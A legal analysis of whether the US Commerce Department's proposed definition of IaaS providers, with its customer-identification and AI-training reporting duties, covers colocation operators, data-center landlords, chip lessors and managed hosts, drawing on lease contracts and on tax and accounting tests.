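Equinix was in this position for several years. In 2020 it bought Packet, which rented out bare-metal servers, and it later announced that it would close the resulting service, Equinix Metal, in June 2026. A bare-metal service is clearly within the proposed definition, but it is less clear how the definition would affect the same operator's cages.

A US person that offers "any" IaaS product is a provider under the Department's definition, so one such product would make the whole company a provider, however small its share of the business.

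The identity checks would still apply only to the server business. A "customer" is someone who contracts with a provider for an IaaS account, and an account is a relationship set up to provide IaaS products, so a company that rents only a cage has no such account. If it also rented one bare-metal server, the operator would have to identify the company and its beneficial owners for that contract, and would then also know who was renting the cage.

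The duty to report AI training is harder to limit to IaaS. Section 7.308 applies to any "covered transaction" that the provider knows of, meaning one by or for a foreign person that could result in a large enough training run. That test does not mention an IaaS account or product, and rent for a cage is a transfer of value, so it can count as a transaction. Read literally, the section would require an operator that rented out a few servers in Texas to report a foreign tenant's training run on the tenant's own chips in Virginia. A rival that sold only cages would not have to report the same run, because it would not be an IaaS provider.

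The words can't be meant literally, because they would then also require a provider to report a deal between two strangers that it had learned about from a newspaper. Some limit must be implied, and there are two candidates. In the preamble, the Department describes reports on transactions that the provider itself engages in. That limit would exclude the strangers' deal but still cover the cage in Virginia. The heading of the proposed rules refers to the use of providers' "products" for AI training, which suggests that the training has to happen on an IaaS product, and that limit would exclude the cage too.

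The wording slightly favors the first limit. The second makes more sense, because whether the government learns of a training run in one building should not depend on whether the landlord rents out servers in another. A cautious operator would file the report. The question would matter much less if the Department dropped the AI reports from a final rule, as it might have to now that the order behind them is no longer in force.

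An operator could also try to avoid the problem by putting its server business in a separate subsidiary. The definition of a provider applies to a "person", which includes a corporation, so a sister company that only rented out cages would seem not to be a provider. Similarly, the Department proposed that foreign subsidiaries of American providers would not themselves count as US providers. But the Department defines "entity" to include a "group" or "subgroup", and it could argue that the two companies are one provider. That argument would be strongest if they shared staff and sales contracts.

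### The colocation example in the proposed rule

The Department considered colocation in at least one place, the last of the four examples that end Section 7.308's account of covered transactions. In that example, Corporation A, a US person, agrees to train a model for Corporation B, a foreign person, on computers "co-located in a facility owned by Corporation C". The Department concludes that the transaction is covered and that A is responsible for reporting the training run.

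This example is better evidence than anything in the preamble, because the examples would be part of the regulation. It includes a building owner, but the Department gave the reporting duty to someone else. To do so, the Department seems to have applied the rule more broadly than its terms allow. Only IaaS providers have to report, yet the example describes A only as a US person, and B may be buying a finished model without ever choosing any software. The natural explanation is that the Department was looking for whoever runs the training and did not consider the building's owner a candidate.

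Still, the Department does not say whether C is a provider, and it may have assigned the report to A only to avoid two reports on one training run. It also does not say who owns the computers. "Co-located" normally means that they do not belong to the owner of the building, but if C owned them and rented them to A, C would be an ordinary IaaS provider and the example would still assign the report to A.

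A bigger limit of the example is that it depends on an American company, Corporation A, standing between the foreign customer and the building. If the foreign company buys the chips itself and rents the cage directly from C, there is no Corporation A, so either C has to report or nobody does. For a plain colocation contract, the better reading is that nobody has to.

### "Certain data center operators"

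Wilson Sonsini did not explain what it meant by "certain data center operators" in its note, but it probably meant operators that also sell cloud services, because it describes the companies with duties under the rule as a defined set of cloud computing providers. Its list of companies that might want to comment on the proposal includes those providing large cloud services, internet infrastructure services and large-scale computing for AI. The list does not mention companies that only house other people's machines, although its final category, "other services at risk", might include them.

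The phrase may also reflect loose usage. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*, an article on export controls, refers to foreign "IaaS (i.e., data center) operators", as if the two were the same thing. The article was discussing the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which refers more carefully to foreign "IaaS providers (e.g., data center providers)".

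That statement is the best evidence for a broad reading of IaaS, since the office that proposed the customer rule made it sixteen months after the proposal. It is limited evidence, though, because it interprets the export regulations and does not define IaaS. More importantly, the data center provider it describes receives the chips, and the Bureau is concerned that the provider will use them to train models for Chinese companies. A colocation operator does not receive its customers' chips in that sense, and it does not train models.

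In its guidance to exporters from the same day, the Bureau of Industry and Security distinguishes the data center from the end user of the chips. It advises a chip seller to get a written statement from the data center that the end user is allowed to operate there, which would make little sense if the data center were always the end user.

There is little public evidence of how operators interpret the definition. In its 2021 request for comment, the U.S. Department of Commerce asked whether the customer records that providers could obtain differed between managed and unmanaged services, or between cloud services and products such as virtual private servers. Its one question on definitions was about foreign subsidiaries, and it did not ask colocation companies to explain their business. In 2024, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked for tighter definitions, protection for companies that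 follow clear rules, better guidance on exemptions, and permission to rely on what customers certify about their AI models. Those requests did not include an exemption for colocation, although the coalition represents data centers. Its members may have thought that cages were obviously outside the rule, or they may have been busy with the parts that plainly affected them. It is unclear whether Equinix, Digital Realty or another large operator filed its own comment.

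The Department could have addressed colocation in a sentence, because another of its agencies already used the term. NTIA, which advises the President on telecommunications, listed colocation as a type of data-center capacity in a request for comment on data centers, and put the number of US data centers at about 5,000. Even allowing for companies that own dozens of them, a rule covering every landlord would be hard to reconcile with an estimate that starts at 25 firms.

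## Wholesale leases, powered shells and build-to-suit campuses

A wholesale landlord supplies far more power and cooling than a colocation operator, but usually fewer of the extras, such as internet transit and technicians' time, that make some colocation contracts hard to classify. A powered-shell landlord supplies even less.

### A wholesale lease

On 28 August 2025, the cloud company CoreWeave leased a building from a subsidiary of Applied Digital, a data-center developer. The lease, published with Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2025), is much larger than most but otherwise fairly typical. It covers six data halls, each with about 40,000 square feet of floor space and 25 megawatts of power for computers.

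CoreWeave pays rent on every kilowatt it has reserved, whether or not it uses the power, and the rate goes up each year. It pays for the building's electricity separately. The public copy of the lease omits the rate and the length of the first term. CoreWeave can extend the lease three times, for five years each. If it leaves early for its own convenience, it owes the base rent for the rest of the term.

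Hut 8 (2025), another developer, announced a 15-year lease worth $7.0 billion for 245 megawatts in Louisiana. That works out to an average of about $1.9 million per megawatt a year, or $159 per kilowatt a month. With rent rising 3 percent a year, the monthly figure would start near $128 and end near $194. The lease is "triple net", meaning that the tenant also pays the property taxes, insurance and maintenance.

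Applied Digital's subsidiary, the landlord, has to finish and test CoreWeave's halls before the rent starts. It then maintains the building, power distribution equipment, batteries, backup power and liquid cooling. CoreWeave installs and maintains its own computers, which the landlord has no duty to repair. The landlord has also waived the liens that property owners can sometimes hold over a tenant's belongings, so it could not simply seize the servers if CoreWeave stopped paying.

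The landlord controls access to the building, provides guards, key cards and cameras, and may monitor everyone who enters or leaves. The public copy of the lease omits the clause on when the landlord's staff may enter the data halls.

CoreWeave may install and run computer and communications equipment in the halls and use them for "general datacenter use". It has promised that neither it nor its owners are under US sanctions. For most subleases, it needs the landlord's consent and must provide the subtenant's name, financial information and, on request, details of the subtenant's ownership. But it may let customers install their own machines in the halls without the landlord's consent. None of the published clauses requires it to tell the landlord what it or its customers compute.

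Smaller contracts divide the work in much the same way. Los Angeles County planned to take a hall with 870 kilowatts of power. The other party would supply the electrical equipment, generators and cooling, and county employees would be there every day to maintain the hardware and software.

### A powered shell

COPT Defense Properties, a landlord to the US government and its defense contractors, also develops data-center shells, mainly in Northern Virginia. According to its *Form 10-K* for 2025, it gives shell tenants "only the land, core building and basic power". The tenants pay for the critical power equipment, the fiber-optic connections and everything else needed to make the building a working data center. COPT typically signs a long triple-net lease before it starts building, with rent increases and several options to extend. It measures its portfolio in square feet, whereas Applied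 Digital charges by the kilowatt.

*Data Center Lease Considerations*, by the real-estate lawyers Bishop and Kuschel (2026), explains that some tenants take on nearly all the maintenance and operation themselves, partly because they want the landlord to stay away once the shell is built. Many also don't want the public to know who they are. A tenant can have so much control over such a site that its accountants ask whether the building belongs on the tenant's balance sheet.

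A powered shell is almost certainly outside the proposed definition. Basic power is the only thing in a shell lease that could be called a "fundamental computing resource", and the landlord might bring it only as far as the building. Even if a court counted cooling as a computing resource, the tenant supplies its own.

### Why a lease is further from the definition than a cage

An IaaS product has to be a "product or service", and a lease is neither in the ordinary sense, because it gives the tenant a right to occupy property. Applied Digital's subsidiary and CoreWeave agreed that they were only landlord and tenant. They also barred subleases whose rent would not qualify as "rents from real property" under the tax code. Real estate investment trusts depend on that category because they pay little corporate tax if they earn their income mainly from property and distribute most of it. Rent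 for movable equipment leased with a building counts only if it makes up no more than 15 percent of the total rent.

AI servers usually cost more than the building around them, so a landlord that is a trust, or hopes to sell to one, has a good reason to leave them out of the lease. The landlord could still rent out the servers through a taxable subsidiary. COPT already uses such a subsidiary for some of its property services.

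None of this would bind the Commerce Department, which can disregard both tax categories and contract labels. Los Angeles County's contract is a license, not a lease, and it would be strange if that made the other party a cloud provider. The property argument is useful mainly because whether a contract grants a property interest usually corresponds to what the landlord supplies.

CoreWeave generally buys its network connections directly from telecommunications companies. Its landlord must let those companies bring fiber into the building and may not charge for the cross-connects that link them to CoreWeave, although CoreWeave must order these through the landlord. COPT's shell tenants pay for their own fiber. The word "networks" in the proposed definition therefore creates very little risk of coverage for most of these landlords, though it creates some for a colocation operator. A landlord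 that also sold internet transit would face the same risk as a colocation operator that did.

Leases are also a poor match for the 2021 order's concern about hackers who keep moving between rented servers, because tenants can't easily leave. CoreWeave would have to pay years of rent to move out, and COPT tells its investors that tenants' spending on their shells creates "high barriers to exit".

A penalty of twice the value of Hut 8's lease would be $14 billion. American courts expect an agency to give fair notice of what it forbids before it punishes anyone, and a landlord could reasonably argue that a definition about running software did not give it that notice.

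### The best case for inclusion

A supporter of the broad reading could point to how data centers are described. Orrick's *Data Centers* (2026), a law firm's leasing guide, advises tenants to check that the infrastructure lets a data center "deliver the computing power" they need. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, asked in its *Request For Comments on Bolstering Data Center Growth, Resilience, and Security* (2024) what challenges data centers face in "supplying computing power" for AI. If a data center supplies computing power, the company that owns and runs it might seem to provide processing.

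Landlords' pricing supports this argument a little. CoreWeave's rent depends on kilowatts rather than floor space. Vantage Data Centers' *Wholesale Datacenter Lease* sets the factor for the tenant's cooling load at 30 percent if the tenant uses at least 40 percent of its available power, and at 40 percent if it uses less or fails to keep hot and cold air apart. Such terms tie the landlord's charges to the tenant's machines much more closely than ordinary rent would.

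The argument is strongest for equipment made specially for AI servers, such as the liquid cooling that CoreWeave's landlord maintains. Unlike electricity, which nearly every business uses, a unit that pumps coolant through racks of chips is useful to few businesses that don't run such servers.

Still, the listed resources all process, store or carry data, and the coolant unit does not. NTIA's loose wording about computing power is also weak evidence, because in the same document NTIA defines data centers as facilities that "house computing machines" and names data-center operators and cloud service providers separately when it asks who is responsible for security. A data center with a tenant's servers in it supplies computing power, but the landlord has supplied only part of that data center.

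If electricity also counted as a "fundamental computing resource", the broad reading would again raise the problem of the utility. CoreWeave may take over the landlord's contract with the electricity company, which would then directly supply CoreWeave with such a resource without providing any computers.

A regulator might also point to the word "equipment" in some leases. TeraWulf (2025), a developer in upstate New York, reported that a subsidiary had leased property at its Lake Mariner campus to the cloud company Fluidstack, including "all structures, equipment, facilities and fixtures". "Equipment" here probably means things like transformers and chillers. *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025), from Cooley, the law firm that advised Fluidstack, describes the deal as giving Fluidstack a site to deploy AI chips. If TeraWulf were also supplying the chips, the answer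 to whether the deal counts as infrastructure as a service would be different.

The definition is better read as excluding the landlord in an ordinary wholesale lease, though the special cooling equipment makes that a little less certain than it is for a shell.

### "Lessee or sub-lessee"

In Executive Order 13984, the President told the Secretary of Commerce to set out how providers should verify any foreign person "acting as a lessee or sub-lessee of these products or services". Data-center tenants are lessees, and many are sub-lessees, so the phrase might suggest that the President had them in mind.

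The first problem is the phrase "of these products or services." These are IaaS products, and the order describes leasing servers, not space. Someone who rents such a server is its lessee. The phrase covers a data-center tenant only if the building is itself an IaaS product, so it can't be used to prove that the building is one.

It also appears in a list of what a provider must do, not in the definition of a provider, so the President was telling companies already under the rule whose identity to check. Elsewhere, the order lets the Secretary exempt a "lessee" that follows good security practices to deter abuse of IaaS products. This exemption makes sense for a company that rents servers and provides them to others.

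The U.S. Department of Commerce seems to have understood the phrase this way. In the preamble, it quotes the phrase when explaining why American companies that resell IaaS should count as providers. On this view, a sub-lessee is a reseller's customer.

Applying the phrase to property leases would produce odd results. At Lake Mariner, Somerset leases about 43.5 acres to Brookings, which subleases them to Akela. Akela leases the data center to Fluidstack, which the TeraWulf contract calls a "sub-subtenant". Each of the three companies above Fluidstack has a lessee or sub-lessee, but nobody would describe all three as cloud providers.

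### Buildings made to order

A build-to-suit deal can be hard to recognize from its contract. COPT builds shells to its customers' specifications. CoreWeave signed for halls that its landlord still had to finish, with rent credits if the halls were late. Hut 8 signed the agreement to design and build its Louisiana project only one day before announcing the lease, according to King & Spalding (2025), the law firm that advised it. A regulator would have to look at what the developer went on to supply, because the timing of construction is a poor guide to that.

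In a build-to-suit project, the customer may choose the voltage, floor strength and coolant pipe layout to suit one model of server. This makes the building less useful to anybody else, which slightly strengthens the argument about specialized equipment. But the developer is following the customer's decisions about computing and has provided no processing. Its case for falling outside the definition is stronger still if it sells the finished building.

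**Operation after handover.** Some customers have never run a data center and want the developer to run theirs. Bishop and Kuschel describe leases in which the landlord maintains everything except the tenant's property, and others in which the tenant is responsible for the premises but hires a company related to the landlord to run them. They advise tenants to secure the right to replace the operator. A new facilities company could then take over the pumps and generators without any computer changing hands, so running that equipment does not seem to amount to supplying the computers.

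The answer could change if the developer's staff also ran the servers. But a customer that truly owned its machines would still be paying for labor, much as a colocation customer does when it buys remote hands.

Developers normally borrow to build and recover the money through rent. Neither this arrangement nor a third company's guarantee of the rent affects who supplies processing. For example, Google agreed to guarantee $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's lease obligations at Lake Mariner, according to Cooley. Although Google is also a cloud provider, this guarantee only commits it to cover rent. The situation would be quite different if a developer paid for the chips and kept ownership of them.

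The developer probably starts to provide computing somewhere between supplying racks and supplying servers. Racks don't process data, even when fitted with power strips and coolant pipes. The internal network is the first component that might count as computing. If the developer owned and ran the switches that join the customer's chips into one cluster, it would be providing a network in a much fuller sense than an operator that sells internet transit, because the training software could not run across the chips without those switches. The customer would still be running that software on its own servers, however. A court could rule either way, so the developer would be unwise to assume it was exempt.

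Whether a developer supplies servers usually determines whether it is a provider. The exception is a developer that buys servers for the customer and sells them along with the building. The words "as a service" and the order's description of servers for rent or lease must exclude an outright sale. Read literally, the definition might include one, since a server is a "product" that provides processing and can run any software, but it would then also include every shop that sells laptops. The developer clearly becomes a provider if it keeps the servers and lets the customer use them.

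### A chain of leases

Suppose a developer leases a Virginia building to an American cloud company for fifteen years. The cloud company installs 50,000 of its own chips and rents them all to a Canadian AI company, which trains a model on them.

Under the lease, the developer supplies a building with power and cooling, so it is probably not a provider. Under the rental contract, the cloud company supplies whole servers on which the Canadian company can run any software it likes, and that is an IaaS product on any reading of the definition. The cloud company would have to verify the identities of the Canadian company and its foreign beneficial owners. It would also have to report a large enough training run, if the Department found the authority to keep the AI reporting requirement.

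Treating the lease as IaaS too would mostly duplicate this work. The cloud company would become the developer's customer and, in effect, its reseller. The U.S. Department of Commerce would generally not require a provider to verify an American customer unless that customer resells any part of its account to a foreign person. The developer might then also have to check the Canadian company, although under a lease like CoreWeave's it would have no right to know who was renting the chips.

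Real leasing chains can include more companies. In Abernathy, Texas, Aligned owns the land, FS AB leases it, and Fluidstack is FS AB's tenant, according to TeraWulf's *Form 10-K*. Fluidstack's cloud platform is to serve an unnamed developer of frontier models from 168 megawatts there, according to Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Joint Venture With TeraWulf* (2025). On Hut 8's Louisiana site, Fluidstack is to run the computing clusters in a partnership with Anthropic, according to Catenaa's *Hut 8 shares jump on AI data center deal with Anthropic*. Fluidstack is the provider if it rents its own servers to the AI company, but it may be one more supplier of space and services if the AI company brings its own.

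A foreign cloud company in the middle of the Virginia chain would be harder to classify, because only a US person can be a provider. If it operated through an American subsidiary, as Fluidstack does at Lake Mariner with a Delaware corporation, that subsidiary would be covered. If it signed everything in its own name, coverage would depend on whether having servers in Virginia made it a "person located in the United States". It would not be a foreign reseller, since it would own its chips and have no IaaS account with an American provider.

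If the Canadian company instead buys the same 50,000 chips and leases the same building directly from the developer, the training run could be the same, but nobody is renting out computers. On the better reading, there is then no provider to identify the Canadian company or report the run, because the company is using its own machines and offering nothing to a customer. The developer may be the only American business still involved, but its lease could be identical to the one it had signed with the cloud company.

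## Rented chips, managed clusters and other mixed contracts

Many AI contracts divide the ownership, upkeep and use of chips among different companies. For example, an investment fund may own the chips, a hosting company may maintain them, and an AI developer may train a model on them. Under the proposed definition, an IaaS provider is anyone who offers a product that "provides processing" or a similar resource. In a three-way contract, that definition could fit two of the companies or none.

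### Whole machines and whole campuses

A company that rents out bare-metal servers is an IaaS provider on any plausible reading, even if it calls the contract a lease, because the definition expressly includes "dedicated" machines. Suppose an American cloud company signs an "equipment lease" that gives a Canadian AI company 1,000 servers, listed by serial number, for three years. The cloud company keeps the servers in its own building and repairs them. In the preamble, the U.S. Department of Commerce describes servers "offered for rent or lease", which fits this contract.

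The provider of a managed cluster also installs the operating system, replaces failing chips during a run, and operates a scheduler, the program that decides which job runs on which chips. The definition includes managed products, so this extra work doesn't take the provider outside it. The only real doubt is whether the customer can run software that the provider did not define in advance. A developer that brings its own training program can, even if it can't change the operating system, but a customer that uploads data and picks a model from the provider's menu probably can't.

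An owner that rents every server on a campus to one customer has still made an offer under the definition, which requires only an offer to "a consumer". A proposal to one company is an offer in the ordinary sense, though the owner might argue that it built the campus for that customer, negotiated the contract over many months, and never "offered" anything to the public. The definition also includes dedicated products, and this applies to each server individually, so if one server rented entirely to a single customer is an IaaS product, each of 5,000 servers rented that way is too.

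It is less clear whether the arrangement is IaaS if the customer also maintains the servers. The customer's own technicians might do the repairs, while the customer holds the keys and passwords and the owner's staff never enter. The owner is then leasing out a building, which is probably not IaaS, along with many computers that it does nothing to run.

### A lessor that delivers chips and runs nothing

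Investors can own chips through an investment vehicle, a company that exists only to hold one group of assets. Suppose an American vehicle buys 50,000 chips, already mounted in servers, and leases them to the Canadian developer for four years. The developer installs them in colocated space and runs them with its own staff. The colocation operator is probably outside the definition because it supplies no chips. The vehicle provides only the hardware. It has no technicians or passwords to the servers, and it may have no employees.

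On the wording alone, the vehicle has a weaker case than any landlord for falling outside the definition. A server is processing equipment, and the developer can run whatever software it likes on it. The definition covers a "product" as well as a service, and it includes unmanaged products, whose provider only has to ensure that they are available. Keeping the servers in the developer's own cage does not clearly change this, because the definition describes virtual servers as "accessible over the internet" but does not say the same of dedicated machines.

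The leasing vehicle's best argument is that leasing out a processor is not providing processing, just as leasing out trucks is not providing haulage. A server does no computing until somebody supplies power, cooling, a network and software. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because a dedicated product is one that provides "the total computing resources of a physical machine", and handing over the machine arguably hands over those resources too.

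Other parts of the proposal help the vehicle more. According to the preamble, IaaS customers avoid "the direct maintenance and operating costs" of the servers, but this developer pays all of them. The word "available" also describes this arrangement poorly. Under the lease accounting standard reproduced in Deloitte's *8.4 Recognition and Measurement*, a lessor can make equipment "available for use" just by giving the customer possession. Commerce, however, refers to "ensuring" that a product is available, which sounds like a continuing duty, and separately defines "availability" as ensuring "timely and reliable access" to information systems. Finance companies that lease out equipment usually make no such promise, and their contracts commonly require the customer to keep paying even if the machines break.

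The vehicle would also struggle to do what the Department expects of a provider. Each provider would have to describe the tools it uses to detect malicious activity and large training runs, and say when it would restrict or close the account of a customer it could not identify. The vehicle cannot monitor the machines and has no account to close. If the developer broke the contract, the vehicle could go to court to get its chips back.

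If delivering a leased computer were enough, the definition would also be too broad. Banks and manufacturers that lease laptops and office servers to ordinary businesses would all be cloud providers, because those machines can all run software the customer chooses. The preamble's "rent or lease" doesn't exclude these lessors, so the limit would have to come from the word "provides" or the ordinary meaning of "as a service".

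The better reading of the definition therefore excludes a lessor that only pays for the chips and delivers them, although it is a close call. The definition would probably cover a lessor that also promised to replace failed chips or to keep a certain share of them working, because the lessor would then bear the maintenance costs that IaaS customers are supposed to avoid. That arrangement would be bare-metal rental in the customer's building.

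An exemption would be an awkward way to settle the matter because it would depend on security practices that deter abuse, and a company with no access to the machines could hardly have such practices.

If the investment vehicle instead leases its chips to a cloud company that rents them to developers, the cloud company is clearly a provider. Treating the vehicle as a provider too would achieve little. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition pointed out that when a reseller deals with the end customer, the owner of the underlying infrastructure may have no reason to hold that customer's contact or payment details. An investment vehicle would have even less reason to hold them.

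### The tax test

Tax lawyers and accountants have long had to separate leases from services, and a regulator might borrow one of their tests. Section 7701(e) of the tax code applies to contracts that purport to be for services but may really be leases. According to the IRS's *Classification of Cloud Transactions and Transactions Involving Digital Content* (2019), a contract looks more like a lease if:

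- the customer has physical possession of the property;
- the customer controls it;
- the customer has a significant economic or possessory interest in it;
- the supplier does not risk losing much income, or facing much higher costs, if the contract is not performed;
- the supplier does not use the property at the same time to provide significant services to others;
- the total price does not substantially exceed the property's rental value.

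Courts have also considered factors such as who operates the equipment, whether the supplier may replace it with comparable equipment, and whether the fee depends on use or on time. No single factor has to be decisive. The whole contract is normally classified as either a lease or a service, even if it has features of both.

For AI hardware, these factors separate the investment vehicle from the bare-metal provider fairly well. The vehicle's customer possesses, controls and operates the chips, and the vehicle bears little risk if they fail. A bare-metal provider keeps the servers in its own building, repairs them, and may owe a credit when they stop working. A rented campus is harder to classify. Only one customer uses the machines and the rent may depend only on time, which suggests a lease, but the provider still houses and repairs them.

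The IRS originally proposed to apply the factors to cloud contracts one at a time. LexBlog's *Proposed Regulations Provide Guidance for Classification of Digital Content Transactions* (2019) noted that the agency classified every cloud transaction in its examples as a service. One example involved servers designated for a particular customer. A commenter whose letter appeared in Tax Notes argued that the factors could not distinguish leases from services, because most of them would be present in either kind of cloud contract.

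The Treasury Department and the IRS dropped the factors for cloud transactions in their final rules, published in the Federal Register (2025). The rules treat every cloud transaction as a service for the international tax provisions they cover. The agencies could not identify a cloud transaction that would properly be a lease. They reasoned that a cloud provider typically keeps possession and economic control of the servers and can replace them with similar ones. They also noted that a server at the customer's premises might not involve "on-demand network access", the core of their definition of a cloud transaction. Such a server would still be subject to section 7701(e), and the vehicle's chips probably would be too.

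The tax test would help the Commerce Department mainly as a checklist. Where the machines are, who repairs them, and who loses money when they stop working are good evidence of whether a supplier is providing computing or just equipment.

The result of the tax test is much less useful for deciding whether a contract is IaaS. A contract can be a lease for tax purposes and still be IaaS, because the proposed definition includes products and the preamble mentions leased servers. Streaming a film is a cloud transaction under the 2025 tax rules but is not IaaS.

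Two commenters on the tax proposal worried about infrastructure providers, such as real estate investment trusts, that lease property to cloud companies. They feared that the way the IRS applied the factors to cloud contracts would change how it applied them to everyone else. If Commerce used the same factors, landlords and chip lessors would have a similar reason to worry.

### The accounting test

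ASC 842, the US accounting standard for leases, uses a different test, which requires an identified asset and customer control of its use. A lease gives the customer "the right to control the use of identified property, plant, or equipment" for a period in return for payment, according to the text in Deloitte's *2.2 Scope Exclusions*.

Deloitte's *3.3 Identified Asset* illustrates the first part with servers. A contract for "Server ABC123" specifies an asset explicitly, while a contract for any server that meets certain requirements does not. An asset can also be identified by implication, such as when the supplier has only one server farm that meets the customer's security needs. However, a named server does not count as an identified asset if the supplier has the right and the practical ability to substitute another throughout the contract, and expects to gain more from the switch than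 it would cost.

The control part depends on who gets the economic benefits of the asset and who decides how and for what purpose it is used. Under the Financial Accounting Standards Board's decision sequence, reproduced in Armanino's *Implementing ASC 842 Decision Flowchart*, a customer that does both has a lease. Who operates the asset matters only if its use is fixed in advance. *Finding the Hidden Lease*, by ELFA, a trade association for equipment lessors, gives cloud storage as a difficult case because the customer may direct the supplier to use a dedicated server that the supplier continues to run.

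On this test, the three-year contract for 1,000 named servers probably contains a lease, because the Canadian company decides what to train on them and the provider would gain little by swapping working machines. Under the 2025 US tax rules, however, the same contract is likely to be a service if the customer has on-demand access to the servers over a network. Neither classification affects whether the contract meets the definition of IaaS.

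ELFA's *Leases vs Service Contracts Under ASC* explains that one contract may contain both lease and service elements. Considering each part separately also makes it easier to classify an agreement that bundles chips, floor space and technicians under the proposed rule, because one part that provides processing is enough to meet the definition of IaaS. The accounting board also tried to discourage companies from adding substitution clauses just to avoid lease accounting. The Department could be equally skeptical of clauses that seem intended only to avoid the IaaS definition.

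Treating every accounting lease as outside the rule would be a serious mistake, because a larger share of a campus makes a lease more likely. A lease requires an identified asset, and for capacity that is not physically separate, Deloitte generally applies a threshold of 90 percent. A customer entitled to 45,000 of the 50,000 chips on a campus, with no right to particular machines, could therefore have an identified asset, while a customer entitled to 40,000 would not. If leases were exempt, the rule could cover someone renting a virtual server for an hour and miss a company training a frontier model on an entire campus.

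### Title or control

"Provides processing" can be read in two ways. On a formal reading, the provider is whoever holds legal title to the chips and lets someone else use them. On a functional reading, it is whoever makes the computing available and can cut it off. An ordinary bare-metal provider owns and runs its machines, so both readings cover it.

Owning the servers can't be a requirement for being a provider. The Department would treat American resellers as providers even though they may own no servers. Its definition of a US product also covers anything owned by a US person "or operated within the territory of the United States", so the owner and the operator can be different companies. If ownership were required, a cloud company could escape the rule by selling all its servers to an investment fund, leasing them back and continuing to rent them to customers, with no change that those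 customers could notice.

A sale and leaseback by the developer shows why legal title to the chips shouldn't be enough either. The Canadian company buys 50,000 chips and starts training a model on them. A month later, it needs cash, so it sells the chips to an American fund and leases them back for four years. The same staff keep running the same training program on the same machines. On the formal reading, the fund has become a cloud provider and may have to report the run. A bank that had instead lent the money and taken the chips as security would have no such duty, although it too could seize them if the developer stopped paying.

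Under the functional reading, the fund is a source of finance, which seems right. American commercial law already treats such a lease as a secured loan if the customer cannot cancel it and can buy the equipment for a token sum at the end.

The formal reading has some practical appeal because title is easy to check. A fund that pays more than a billion dollars for chips will also have investigated the company that leases them from it, so passing on that company's name would take little extra work. These are sensible reasons to cover chip lessors in a new rule, but they don't show that the lessors provide processing under the proposed rule.

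The functional reading is the broader of the two when the customer owns the chips. A developer might own its chips but hire a hosting company to run them. The host installs the operating systems, holds the administrator passwords, schedules the jobs and could lock the developer out. Apart from supplying the chips, it does nearly everything the provider of a managed cluster does.

As with remote hands, the host is probably still outside the definition if the developer can, in practice, dismiss it and take the machines away. That becomes doubtful if the contract prevents removal for the life of the chips, or if the host puts the chips in a shared pool and gives the developer a right to some amount of computing in return. In a shared pool, the developer may be running its model on somebody else's chips, so its ownership of particular machines matters much less.

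A host can also become a provider through its own equipment. Large clusters need storage systems and ordinary servers that control the chips. If the host owns some of those servers and lets the developer run its own programs on them, the servers are an IaaS product. A host that rents the developer's idle chips to other companies is a provider to those companies, even though it owns none of the chips.

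The functional reading also needs a limit. A landlord or an electricity company can stop a training run by cutting the power, but neither makes computing available. The ability to cut off a customer is therefore useful evidence only when the company already supplies or manages the computers.

The definition is hardest to apply when two suppliers divide the work. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition presumed that a provider must both own and operate its equipment. If so, a developer could lease chips from one company and hire another to run them, and neither supplier would be a provider, even though together they would supply what looks exactly like a bare-metal service.

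If the two suppliers belong to the same group, the Department could again argue that they are a single provider. The proposal's anti-evasion language would do little to support that argument. The definition of a "transaction" includes arrangements designed to evade section 7.307, which contains only the special measures against particular foreign persons and jurisdictions. If the suppliers are unrelated and the developer chose each of them separately, the better reading is that neither is a provider.

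On the whole, the functional reading fits the proposal better, because it explains why resellers count and why providers are supposed to be able to restrict accounts. But the definition contains no express test of control, so a court could reasonably start with who owns the chips and then ask what else the supplier does.

### Where each arrangement falls

The table gives the better reading of the proposed text for each arrangement. "Inside" means the named supplier would be an IaaS provider, assuming it is a US person.

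| Arrangement | Supplier in question | Reading | Words that decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare-metal servers in the supplier's building, under a "lease" or any other name | Server owner | Inside | "Dedicated" products |
| Managed cluster on which the customer runs its own training program | Cluster provider | Probably inside | "Managed" products; software "that is not predefined" |
| Every server on a campus, maintained by the owner | Campus owner | Inside | All the resources of "a physical machine" for "a single person" |
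| Every server on a campus, maintained by the customer | Campus owner | Unclear | "Provides processing" |
| Chips leased to a developer that runs and repairs them | Investment vehicle | Unclear, leaning outside | "Provides processing" |
| Chips leased to a developer, with the lessor replacing failures | Lessor | Probably inside | "Dedicated" products; ensuring that the product "is available" |
| Chips leased to a cloud company that rents them out | Cloud company | Inside | "Offers" an IaaS product |
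| Developer sells its chips and leases them back | Investment fund | Probably outside | "Provides processing" |
| Cloud company sells its servers, leases them back and keeps renting them out | Cloud company | Inside | "Offers" an IaaS product |
| Customer-owned chips run by a host, which the customer can replace | Host | Probably outside | "Provides processing" |
| Customer-owned chips in a pool shared with other customers | Host | Unclear | "Provides processing" |
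| Customer-owned chips, with host-owned servers that can run the customer's programs | Host | Inside, for its own servers | "Processing, storage, networks, *or* other" resources |
| Chips from one company and operation by another in the same group | The group | Probably inside | "Group", in the definition of an entity |
| Chips from one company and operation by an unrelated one | Either company | Unclear, leaning outside | "Provides processing" |

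## Which customers a covered provider would have to identify

A covered provider would have to verify only its foreign customers and the foreign individuals who own or control its customers. An American laboratory training a model in the United States would usually involve neither, so the provider would not report the training run whether the laboratory rented servers, put its own in a colocation cage, or leased a whole building. The treatment of colocation and leases therefore matters only for some customers with a foreign connection.

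### Who counts as foreign

These are the main definitions in AGORA's copy of the proposed text, slightly shortened.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| US person | A US citizen, a lawful permanent resident, an entity organized under US law (including its foreign branches), or "any person located in the United States" |
| Foreign customer | A person or company that contracts with a provider for an IaaS account and is not a US person |
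| Beneficial owner | An individual who exercises substantial control over a customer, or who owns or controls at least 25 percent of it |
| Reseller | A person or company that holds an IaaS account in order to offer the products to third parties |
| US IaaS product | An IaaS product that belongs to a US person or operates on US territory |
| US IaaS provider | A US person that offers any IaaS product |

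A company's nationality depends on the law it was formed under, so a Delaware corporation is a US person even if a Canadian company owns every share.

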